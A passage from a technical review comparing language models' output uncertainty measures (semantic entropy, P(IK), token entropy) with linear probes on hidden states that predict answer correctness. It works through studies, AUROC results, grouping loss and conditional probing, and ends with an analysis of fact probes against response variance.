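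Orgad and colleagues predict whether the model's own answer is right, a label that depends on both the facts and what the model wrote. P(IK) is instead an estimate, made before the model answers a question, of how often it will answer correctly.

The four questions from the previous section show how much these labels can differ. The supplied statements are invented, and the P(IK) label is the fraction of the ten samples that are correct.

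| | Model's ten answers | Supplied statement and its label | Label for the model's own answer | P(IK) label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Charles Darwin" × 10 | "Charles Dickens wrote The Origin of Species": false | right | 1.0 |
| B | "Sydney" × 10 | "The capital of Australia is Canberra": true | wrong | 0.0 |
| C | "1989" × 4, other years × 6 | "The Berlin Wall fell in 1990": false | right for "1989", wrong for the others | 0.4 |
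| D | "Iron" × 5, "It's iron" × 5 | "The metal with the symbol Fe is iron": true | right | 1.0 |

Questions A and B have the same semantic entropy but opposite labels for the model's own answer. A correctness probe could therefore separate them if their hidden states differ in a way it can detect, but there is some reason to doubt that they do. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes recognised questions with more than ten distinct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions like B, where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

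On question C, a probe at the answer token can give "1989" and "1990" different scores. A probe at the end of the question must give both answers the same score, because the hidden state there is the same whichever answer the model samples. At best, it can predict the 0.4.

A language model has no built-in marker of who wrote a token. If the preceding text is the same, "Sydney" produces the same hidden states whether the model generated it or an experimenter typed it. But a dataset of supplied answers can include errors the model would almost never make, such as "Charles Dickens wrote The Origin of Species". The model's own errors were all likely enough for it to generate, so they are probably harder to tell from right answers.

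*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that when models of several sizes judged answers by P(True), all of them could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones if smaller models had written them. That experiment didn't use probes, but it suggests that a high AUROC on supplied statements could overstate how well the same method would detect a model's own errors.

### P(IK) and the difficulty of the question

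To train P(IK), the Anthropic researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training set, so the best prediction for that question was 20/30. They added a small classifier that made this prediction at the last token of the question.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also trained the whole language model along with the classifier, so its P(IK) is not a probe of an unchanged model. Training may have altered the hidden states to make success easier to predict. The result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but it is weaker evidence about what the hidden states contained before training. The 52-billion-parameter classifier was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864, counting a question as known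 if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

P(IK) estimates the model's chance of answering a particular input correctly, and that input can include helpful text. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the classifier had never trained on inputs with articles. A model can also have a high success rate without much knowledge. For example, a model that answers "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100" with a random integer from that range will be right about three times in four.

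A more serious problem is that some questions are hard for almost every model. A classifier could predict success quite well by learning which questions are hard in general, without using anything specific to the model. To test for this, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly:

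| | Average P(IK) from model A | Average P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 questions that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 questions that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model had a higher P(IK) on the questions it got right, but only by 0.05 to 0.07. The researchers then trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own. A classifier built on B predicted B's success with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for one built on A. Both classifiers predicted A's success with an AUROC of 0.863. So P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but most of its predictive performance in this test could come from the general difficulty of the questions.

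### Predicting success without changing the model

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the question-only approach to six unchanged open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. One of the six is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning. They gave each model three worked examples and then had it answer TriviaQA questions at a temperature of 0. They stored the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had generated anything, and marked the answer as right or wrong. Because each model answered each question only once, the label is always 0 or 1. Question C would get a label of 1 if the model answered "1989", although its P(IK) label is 0.4.

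They compared the probe with two baselines. The first was the language model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. The second was a set of classifiers trained on the text of the question, without access to the language model's hidden states. An OpenAI embedding model turned each question into 3,072 numbers, and either a logistic regression or boosted decision trees (a more flexible, non-linear method) used those numbers to predict whether the language model would be right.

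The AUROCs below come from training and testing on different TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence needs no training.

| Model | Probe | Question text, logistic regression | Question text, decision trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.847 | 0.643 |
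| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.619 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.898 | 0.570 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.515 |

The probe beats stated confidence by 0.12 to 0.30, but stated confidence is a weak baseline because it is close to chance for two of the models. This is not surprising for Llama 3.1 8B, a base model that has not been trained to follow requests to state its confidence.

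The classifiers that use only the question text are harder for the probe to beat. On TriviaQA, logistic regression on the text outperforms the probe for five of the six models, and the decision trees outperform it for all six. A classifier can therefore predict a model's success on TriviaQA quite well without its hidden states, probably by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. The comparison slightly favors the text over the hidden states, because the probe uses a difference of averages, which is a cruder classifier than a fitted logistic regression. The probe trained on TriviaQA did better than the text classifiers on most of the other datasets, which suggests that it also uses information less specific to one set of questions.

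When the researchers applied the TriviaQA probe for Mistral 7B to questions about people's birth years, the right answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A wrong answer with a high score gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. These scores would fit a probe that partly detects how familiar the person is to the model, since a model usually answers correctly about familiar people but can also be slightly wrong.

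The study has no baseline computed from token probabilities or sampled answers, so it can't show whether the probe predicts errors better than output uncertainty does.

### An uncertainty score from linear models

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) compare their method with output-based scores in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* They call it uncertainty quantification, but they train it to predict whether answers are right, so it is a correctness probe in the sense used here.

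Their method looks at how hidden states change between layers. Each number in the hidden state changes by some amount $y$ from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$. Dakhmouche and colleagues fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from the hidden state $h_{l-1}$, once on questions the model got right and once on questions it got wrong. They use Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution for $y$ instead of a single prediction. For a new answer, they compute

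$$\log \frac{p(y \mid h_{l-1}, \text{right})}{p(y \mid h_{l-1}, \text{wrong})}$$

which is positive when the change is more typical of right answers. This gives one value for each number at each layer. They keep the 100 most informative values and combine them in a logistic regression that gives many of them a weight of zero.

On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the output-based score is the probability of the option the model chose. The probe and this probability had the same AUROC to two decimals for Llama 3.1 8B (0.81) and Ministral 8B (0.79). For SmolLM3 3B, the probe had 0.77 and the probability 0.74. The gap was large only for Qwen3 8B, where the probe had 0.83 and the probability 0.65. Qwen3 8B's output probabilities were also badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.26. Recalibrating them on marked answers cut the error to 0.01 but did not improve the ranking.

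The layer-by-layer models seem to contribute very little, since a logistic regression on the raw hidden states had AUROCs within 0.003 of the full method's on all four language models. An ordinary probe could therefore extract most of the useful information. How much this information added beyond what the output probability provided varied widely among the language models.

The gap was larger on TriviaQA, where the probe had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on the four models, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.74 to 0.83 for P(True). For this test, Dakhmouche and colleagues used a plain probe on the hidden states and asked the model to evaluate its answer first, so the probe could draw on that evaluation. The probe also learned from marked answers, which semantic entropy does not use. The result is good evidence that hidden states can improve error detection when marked answers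 are available, but it does not isolate what the hidden states contribute.

### What a high AUROC shows

A high AUROC on new questions shows that a simple classifier can read information about correctness from the hidden state. Belinkov notes that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the hidden state and the property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This quantity has an upper limit. The model computes the hidden state from the text $x$, and computation cannot add information about $z$ that the text did not contain:

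$$I(z; f_l(x)) \leq I(z; x)$$

A sufficiently powerful classifier with enough data could therefore predict correctness at least as well from the text as from the hidden state. This helps explain the strong text classifiers in *No Answer Needed*. A linear probe can show that the information is easy to extract from the hidden state. Belinkov describes a disagreement among researchers about how simple a probe should be. Some argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Others prefer linear probes because a complex one may learn to compute the property instead of extracting it.

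A low AUROC doesn't prove that the information is missing. It may be present at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

A probe can reach a high AUROC even if the model computes no estimate of its own reliability. Suppose the hidden state represents that a question asks for a birth year and that the person is obscure, because the model needs both facts to write a plausible answer. A probe trained on answers marked correct or incorrect can learn from those marks that this combination usually leads to errors, whether or not the model itself combines the two facts into a judgement that it is likely to be wrong.

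Even if the model computes such an estimate, it might not act on it. Belinkov calls this gap between the probe and the original model a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the probe's AUROC does not depend on what the model does with the hidden state afterwards. He cites experiments in which probes could read a property from models that did not need it for their training task. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the hidden states and checking whether the answers change.

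Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and selected the one their probe scored highest. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this improved accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. They conclude that a model can encode which answer is right and still generate a wrong one. The largest gains are harder to interpret, since they include questions chosen because the model usually gave one particular wrong answer. Picking the most common answer almost always fails on those questions, so any method that sometimes picks another answer can improve accuracy. The overall improvement does not depend on that selection, but the probe was trained on thousands of answers marked for correctness, which the model did not have when it generated its own.

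## What it would mean for the two to be the same

Output uncertainty and correctness probes can both separate right answers from wrong ones, so it is tempting to treat them as two measurements of one thing. That could mean any of four claims:

- Same target: both scores estimate the same quantity.
- Same ranking: both scores put the same answers in the same order.
- Same information: someone who has one score could not predict correctness any better by adding the other.
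- Same computation: the same process inside the model gives rise to both scores.

### How one claim can hold while another fails

Two scores can estimate the same quantity and still rank answers differently. Suppose two researchers each sample ten answers per question and compute semantic entropy. On question C, one might draw "1989" four times and the other seven times. Their entropies would differ by chance, and over many questions their rankings would too.

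Scores with different targets can also sort answers the same way. Suppose a model gets birthdays right whenever its samples agree and wrong whenever they disagree. On those questions, semantic entropy separates right from wrong answers perfectly, as a perfect correctness probe would. Adding one confident error, like "Sydney" in question B, would make the two scores sort the answers differently.

If two scores put all the answers in the same order without ties, they carry the same information, because each can be converted into the other. But two scores can also carry the same information about correctness while ordering the answers differently. Suppose 100 easy answers each have a 90% chance of being right and 100 hard ones each have a 50% chance. Both scores rank every easy answer above every hard one, but within each group they rank the answers in opposite orders, both unrelated to correctness.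 Each score then predicts correctness only by separating easy answers from hard ones, so neither adds anything to the other, even though their rank correlation is only 0.50.

A moderate correlation between two methods is therefore not enough to show that they capture different signals. Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, in *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, found only moderate correlations between methods and suggested that the signals may differ. Phillips and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 between semantic entropy and a correctness probe, and both groups may still be right.

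Agreement between scores is also weak evidence of a shared computation. A mercury thermometer and an infrared one can give the same readings although they work in different ways. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained text classifiers that never used the language model's hidden states. Even if such a classifier ranked answers exactly as semantic entropy does, the two would not share a computation. Conversely, token entropy and a probe on the last layer can start from the same hidden state and still rank answers differently, because they use it differently.

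### Why the targets differ

Output uncertainty depends only on the model's output distribution. Correctness also depends on which answer is true. For a question $x$ with true answer $t(x)$, and an answer $a$ from the model:

$$\text{uncertainty} = F\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad \text{correctness} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = t(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $F$ could be the entropy. Entropy stays the same when two answers swap probabilities. If a model gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats, and it is also 0.33 if "Sydney" has the 0.9. The most probable answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. Questions A and B are the extreme case, with zero entropy for both and opposite correctness.

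If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, the model's ten answers to question B would become correct, but their semantic entropy would stay at zero. A trained correctness probe's score would not change either, because it depends only on the hidden state and the probe's fixed weights. After training, both scores are therefore facts about the model. Facts about the world enter a correctness probe through its training labels, so training one requires an answer key, whereas computing entropy does not.

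How closely a model's uncertainty follows correctness depends on its training, and can change during it. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) tested this link every 25 training steps during the fine-tuning of Gemma 2 2B on school-level maths problems. The paper's measure of how well entropy tracks correctness rose steadily and became positive.

A score computed inside the model may also measure something other than correctness. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a measure of how widely activity spreads inside Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The measure separated known athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for semantic entropy. At separating right answers from wrong ones, semantic entropy reached 0.78 to 0.87 and the internal measure failed. The larger models also answered more consistently about familiar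 people, even when the consistent answer contained an invented detail. Familiarity, consistency and correctness are therefore different targets, although they often occur together.

### Why calibration leaves room for a probe

A hidden state $h$ adds information to an uncertainty score $u$ exactly when correctness still depends on $h$ among answers with the same $u$:

$$P(\text{right} \mid u, h) \neq P(\text{right} \mid u)$$

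Good calibration does not rule this out. A model might give its top answer a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 questions and get 80 right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on them. Its hidden states might still separate the questions into 50 familiar ones, of which it gets 48 right, and 50 obscure ones, of which it gets 32 right. The output probability is the same for every answer, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that detects the split and assigns probabilities of 0.96 and 0.64 to the two groups has an AUROC of 0.75. It also lowers the average cross-entropy loss for predicting correctness from 0.50 to 0.41 nats.

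Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this problem for classifiers in general. They give the example of a cancer test that assigns a group of people a risk of 0.6. Exactly 60% of them have cancer, so the test is calibrated, but the group could combine people who all have cancer with people of whom only 20% do. If error is the average squared difference between confidence and the 0-or-1 mark, it splits into three parts:

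$$\text{error} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Calibration loss comes from a gap between a confidence level and the share of answers at that level that are right. Grouping loss comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. Irreducible loss would remain even if each answer's chance of being right were known. For the 100 questions, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.0256 and the irreducible loss is 0.1344, for a total of 0.16.

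Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found grouping loss in Mistral 7B. They asked it for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with other samples. The scores were close to the observed shares of right answers overall, and satisfactory for American and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree to form groups from the model's top-layer hidden states. By their estimate, the total error was 0.114, of which the calibration loss was 0.013 and the grouping loss at least 0.002. The hidden states therefore held some information that the consistency score lacked, but the amount the researchers could detect was small on average.

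It should arguably be small. In the 100-question example, the model could lower its loss by giving its top answers probabilities of 0.96 or 0.64 instead of always 0.8. If the hidden state already separates the questions this clearly, training should have found that improvement. The theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't prove this, because it covers only adjustments based on the model's semantic confidence, not on the rest of its hidden state. But its reasoning applies to any improvement that is easy to learn.

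The argument is weaker for mistakes that many people make and for models further trained with reinforcement learning, because in both cases the output probabilities can differ from the chances of being correct. A probe also learns from thousands of answers labeled correct or incorrect, all to one kind of question, and such questions may have made up a tiny part of the model's training text.

### Measuring what a probe adds

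Comparing the AUROC of a probe with that of an uncertainty score doesn't show whether the probe adds information. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with low uncertainty, of which 50 are right, and 40 with high uncertainty, of which 10 are right. The uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.79. Suppose a probe flags 8 of the 10 wrong answers with low uncertainty and gives every other answer the same score. Its AUROC is only 0.60, but putting the flagged answers last and ranking the rest by uncertainty gives an AUROC of 0.91.

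In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) propose a test that avoids this mistake. They train one classifier on a baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the hidden state, then take the difference in performance. They developed the method for linguistic properties. In RoBERTa, an older language model, a plain comparison suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. The conditional test showed that the model lost only the information that the word itself already provided. Here, the baseline would be the uncertainty score. In the 100-question example, the difference in cross-entropy is 0.09 nats.

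Phillips and colleagues ran a reduced version of this test, using the probe's score instead of the whole hidden state. They combined that score with semantic entropy in a logistic regression, on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The combination had a higher AUROC than the probe alone in all 12 model-dataset pairs, but beat semantic entropy alone in only 5. For Qwen3 4B on trivia, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910. For Ministral 8B on medical questions, it lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628.

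An extra score can't remove information, so the falls must come from how the regression combined the scores or from chance. Phillips and colleagues trained the regression on the same questions as the probe. The probe's scores look more reliable on those questions than on new ones, so the regression probably relied on the probe too much. The test sets also had only about 150 questions each. The results are fairly good evidence that semantic entropy adds to a probe, and mixed evidence that a probe adds to semantic entropy.

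Qwen3 4B's trivia answers with zero semantic entropy are a more direct test, because semantic entropy cannot distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. The probe's scores for these answers varied, and it often scored the wrong ones as riskier. But even when ten samples agree, the model might sometimes give a different answer, so a probe could improve on the measured entropy just by estimating the same output distribution more precisely.

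This problem is general. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that sorting scores into coarse bins inflates the apparent grouping loss, because each bin then mixes answers whose original scores differed. Small samples also bias entropy estimates downwards. If a model spreads its answers evenly over 20 birthdays, the true entropy is 3.00 nats, but an estimate from ten samples can't exceed 2.30. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared estimates from typical sample sizes with estimates from 100 samples and found this bias. A convincing test of what a probe adds would therefore need many more than ten samples per question.

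Combining two output-based scores does not solve the problem of confident errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities with the spread of meanings across several samples, but still reports that errors the model makes consistently and confidently are hard to identify.

### What the last layer determines

The hidden state of the last token after the last layer determines the output distribution for the next token, and therefore token entropy. A sufficiently flexible probe could compute the entropy exactly from this hidden state, so token entropy can't add anything to what such a probe could extract. The hidden state may still contain information about correctness that token entropy doesn't, since many different hidden states lead to the same entropy.

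A linear probe generally can't calculate entropy from the hidden state. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and let $d$ be the difference between their logits, which is a linear function of the hidden state. The entropy is 0.19 nats at $d = -3$, 0.69 at $d = 0$ and 0.19 at $d = 3$. A linear function of $d$ can't rise and then fall like this. A linear probe can still predict entropy well if something else in the hidden state rises and falls with entropy, which depends on the particular model.

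"Same information" therefore needs a qualification about the kind of probe. Hewitt and colleagues measure the information that a family $\mathcal{V}$ of probes can use. The uncertainty about correctness $c$ that remains after using $h$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f[h](c)\right]$$

This is ordinary conditional entropy if the family contains every possible function. Replacing each sentence with a unique whole number would then lose no information, although no simple probe could use the numbers. If the family contains only linear probes, token entropy can add usable information to the last hidden state, even though that state determines the entropy.

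Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which Zhou and colleagues used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that this level reflects the model's confidence. Their score groups sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but uses the logits directly. They report that it detects errors significantly better than semantic entropy. If so, the hidden states contain information about correctness that the output distribution does not. But training does not fix the overall level of the logits, so the objection to Zhou and colleagues' score applies here too.

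Uncertainty over whole answers is harder to compute from one hidden state. If a model answers in full sentences, its first token may be "The" with a probability near 1, even if the answer could still be either "Canberra" or "Sydney". The token entropy is then close to zero while the semantic entropy is high. The model also uses hidden states from earlier layers and earlier tokens to produce the later tokens, so a single hidden state may not contain enough to compute the semantic entropy, though a probe may be able to predict it.

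### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested how well a linear probe can make that prediction. Their semantic entropy probe uses a method similar to a correctness probe's, but it predicts output uncertainty.

For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and stored hidden states at the end of the question and the end of the answer. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed the discrete semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that kept the entropies on each side as close as possible to that side's average, and trained a logistic regression to predict "high" or "low" from the hidden state. On questions A to D, the entropies are 0, 0, 1.47 and 0, so the labels would be low, low, high and low. The probe therefore learns to give A and B the same label,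 whereas a correctness probe learns to give them opposite labels. Training the probe requires no answer key, and using it afterward requires no extra samples.

The models were Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and Llama models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, all at least two years old. On four question sets, the probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, and did only slightly worse when applied before the model had generated any of its answer. Some of the highest figures have a trivial explanation. One set of biomedical questions contains many yes-no questions, which usually have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible, so a probe can do well on this set just by detecting them.

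Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had not been trained with such passages, so it responds to more than the question's topic. But accuracy also rose from 26% to 78%, and a good correctness probe should have responded in much the same way, so the experiment can't show whether the probe tracks semantic entropy or correctness.

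As predictors of wrong answers, the two kinds of probe were about equal when training and test questions came from the same dataset. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favor of correctness probes to 0.028 in favor of semantic entropy probes. When Kossen and colleagues tested each probe on datasets it had not trained on, semantic entropy probes did better for every model:

| Model | Lead of semantic entropy probe on new datasets | Layers used, semantic entropy | Layers used, correctness |
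|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 0.105 | 28–32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3 Mini (32 layers) | 0.099 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
| Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | 0.077 | 28–32 | 18–22 |
| Llama 2 70B (80 layers), short and long answers | 0.022 to 0.079 | 74–80 | 75–80 |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | 0.062 | 76–80 | 31–35 |

Semantic entropy computed directly from ten samples still did better than either probe. The layers in the table were among the best for each target. In three models, the best layers for predicting correctness were much earlier than those for predicting semantic entropy, which would fit two separate sources of information. In the other two, the layers were close together or in the opposite order. Since AUROC often changes little between neighbouring layers, these differences are weak evidence about the model's computation.

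Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why semantic entropy probes outperform correctness probes on new datasets. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so hidden states may represent it more directly than correctness, which depends on outside facts and sometimes on noisy grading. In support of this, they found that probes predicted semantic entropy with higher AUROCs than they predicted correctness. The second is that a correctness probe may learn shortcuts that work on only one dataset, such as which subjects the model is bad at. Noisy grading could have contributed, because the researchers graded short answers by word overlap, but it can't be the whole explanation, since semantic entropy probes also did better on long answers graded by GPT-4.

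Later results favor the shortcut explanation. *The Confidence Manifold* found that correctness probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly, but training on several datasets together largely fixed this. The advantage of semantic entropy probes may therefore depend partly on how narrow the training data are. Within single datasets, Phillips and colleagues found that the correctness probe's AUROC, averaged over their four models, was 0.06 higher on trivia, 0.05 higher on medical questions, and level on biomedical ones. Their semantic entropy probe scored 0.04 to 0.09 below the sampled semantic entropy it was trained to predict.

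The difference in targets matters most for confident errors. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on stand-ins for entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, which supplies both kinds for each question. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score, because both answer the same question.

Several researchers who developed semantic entropy probes later studied factuality directly. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues found that hidden states strongly predict whether long texts are factual, about as well as methods that need many samples.

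*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for error detection, includes a method called a "semantic entropy probe" but trains it on answers labelled correct or hallucinated. The method is therefore a correctness probe in the sense used here, and its results do not show how well a probe trained on semantic entropy would do.

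## Whether facts that are hard to probe are also answered inconsistently

Some probes predict a fact itself rather than whether an answer is correct. For example, a probe might predict the year George Washington died, 1799, from the model's hidden state for his name. Its training labels come from a reference source, so they do not depend on the model's answers. *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these probes work less well for items on which the model's answers vary more.

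A correctness probe gives each answer a score, which researchers can compare with that answer's uncertainty. A fact probe only gives a year or a location, with no measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues therefore compared uncertainty with a single number for the probe's performance on a whole group of items. Their result shows which groups of facts are hard to probe, but not whether a probe and an uncertainty score would flag the same wrong answers, so it can't establish any of the four kinds of sameness described in the previous section.

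Their main measure of performance is $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true year for item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average true year in the group. $R^2$ is 1 if every prediction is perfect and 0 if the probe always predicts the average. If three people died in 1700, 1800 and 1900 and the probe predicts 1720, 1790 and 1880, $R^2$ is 1 − 900/20,000, or 0.955.

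### The experiment

Wang and colleagues could not train a probe to predict the prices of fashion products on Amazon, and GPT-4 gave very inconsistent answers when they asked it for the same prices. This gave them the idea that facts that are hard to probe might also be answered inconsistently. To test this more widely, they used six datasets from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which had shown that linear probes can predict dates and locations from a model's hidden states. Three datasets concern time: the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release years of 31,321 songs, films and books, and the publication years of 28,389 *New York Times* headlines. The other three give the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City.

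The procedure was the same for each dataset and each of six instruction-tuned models with 8 to 72 billion parameters:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically 20, at a temperature of 1. One prompt was "Return the death year of George Washington".
2. Compute the variance of the answers.
3. Sort the items from most to least uncertain and divide them into overlapping windows. For Llama 3.1 8B, each window has 6,000 items and starts 1,000 items after the previous one. The other models have longer hidden states, which require more training data, so their windows have 8,000 or 12,000 items.
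4. Train a separate probe on four fifths of each window and compute $R^2$ on the rest, averaging over five random splits. The probe is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its input is the hidden state of the item's last token, at a layer past the middle of the model.
5. Compute the rank correlation between average variance and $R^2$ across the windows.

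The table gives the Spearman correlations. A value of −1 would mean that the probe always did better in windows with lower average variance.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | −0.98 | −0.88 | −0.83 | −0.92 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Artworks | −0.99 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
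| News | −0.71 | −0.98 | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| New York City | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.88 |
| United States | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| World | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

The row for the United States is blank because only four of the models have a result there: −0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, −0.94 for Qwen 2.5 14B, −0.87 for Mistral Small and −0.96 for Gemma 2. Wang and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B because both answered consistently about almost every US place, so there was little variation to correlate. For a similar reason, they used only the 20,000 most uncertain items in the world dataset. If the link is general, probes for the two omitted models should work about equally well on all groups of US places, which would be useful to test.

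The weakest results are for the two Qwen models on news headlines, where Kendall's rank correlation is only −0.45 and −0.41. This correlation counts how many pairs of windows are in the same order on both measures. Using variance may partly explain the weak results, because a single extreme answer can dominate it. Suppose a model dates one headline to 2015 nineteen times and to 1915 once, and dates another to 2011 ten times and to 2019 ten times. The first headline has the higher variance (475 versus 16) but the lower entropy (0.20 versus 0.69 nats). When Wang and colleagues used entropy instead, the rank correlations for these two models on news were between −0.81 and −0.94.

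The choice of measure also affects how linear the relation looks. On the three time datasets, the Pearson correlation with $R^2$ ranged from −0.07 to −0.73 for variance and from −0.89 to −0.99 for entropy. Temperature and prompt mattered less. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation was fairly stable at temperatures from 0.1 to 1 and ranged from −0.78 to −0.98 across four simple prompts about death years.

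### The proposed explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model and the probe rely on the same features, meaning the individual numbers in the hidden state. When a model's answers vary, different answers may depend on different features, so more features would matter overall and a linear probe would be harder to fit.

To find the features that matter, they used AttnLRP, a relevance-attribution method that works backwards from an answer through the layers and scores each feature's contribution. They then set the least relevant features to zero and measured how well a probe worked. On historical figures, a probe trained on complete hidden states did about as well with only the most relevant 30% of features. When they retrained the probe on the reduced hidden states, 20% was enough.

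This suggests that the features behind the answer also contain the information the probe uses. But 20% of a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B is still 819 numbers, and many of them may contain the same information. A random 20% might also work well, so a comparison with random features would make the evidence much stronger.

A second test compared 5,000 historical figures with low uncertainty to 5,000 with high uncertainty. The probe needed about 20% of the features to approach its full $R^2$ on the low-uncertainty group and about 40% on the high-uncertainty group. To put people in roughly the right order, it needed 5% and 10%. For artworks, those percentages were 5% and 30%. The direction of these differences fits the explanation, but the results do not show that the extra features cause the probe's difficulty.

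For that step, the paper relies on a bound from the theory of sparse regression, where only a few of the available features matter:

$$L(\hat{w}) - \hat{L}(\hat{w}) \leq C\sigma^2 \sqrt{\frac{s \log d}{n}}$$

The left side is the gap between a regression's error on new data and its error on the training data. On the right, $s$ is the number of features that matter, $d$ is the total number of features, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ reflects the noise, and $C$ is a constant. The bound holds with high probability. Doubling $s$, for example from 20% to 40% of the features, raises the bound by a factor of 1.41.

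The bound makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it, for three reasons. A higher upper bound does not mean that the actual error is higher. The bound is also for lasso regression, which sets many weights to exactly zero, whereas ridge regression generally keeps them all. And $s$ counts the features needed to predict the true year, while AttnLRP finds the features that contribute to the model's answer, which may be wrong.

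### How much the correlations show

The windows overlap heavily, so they are not independent observations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the historical figures fill about 32 windows, and neighbouring windows share 5,000 of their 6,000 names. Only six windows could fit without overlap. For the two largest models, New York City provides only about eight windows of 12,000 places, and even the first and last share about 5,000 places. Because each new window replaces only a small part of the data, $R^2$ will tend to change smoothly, and a steady trend can produce a correlation near −1.

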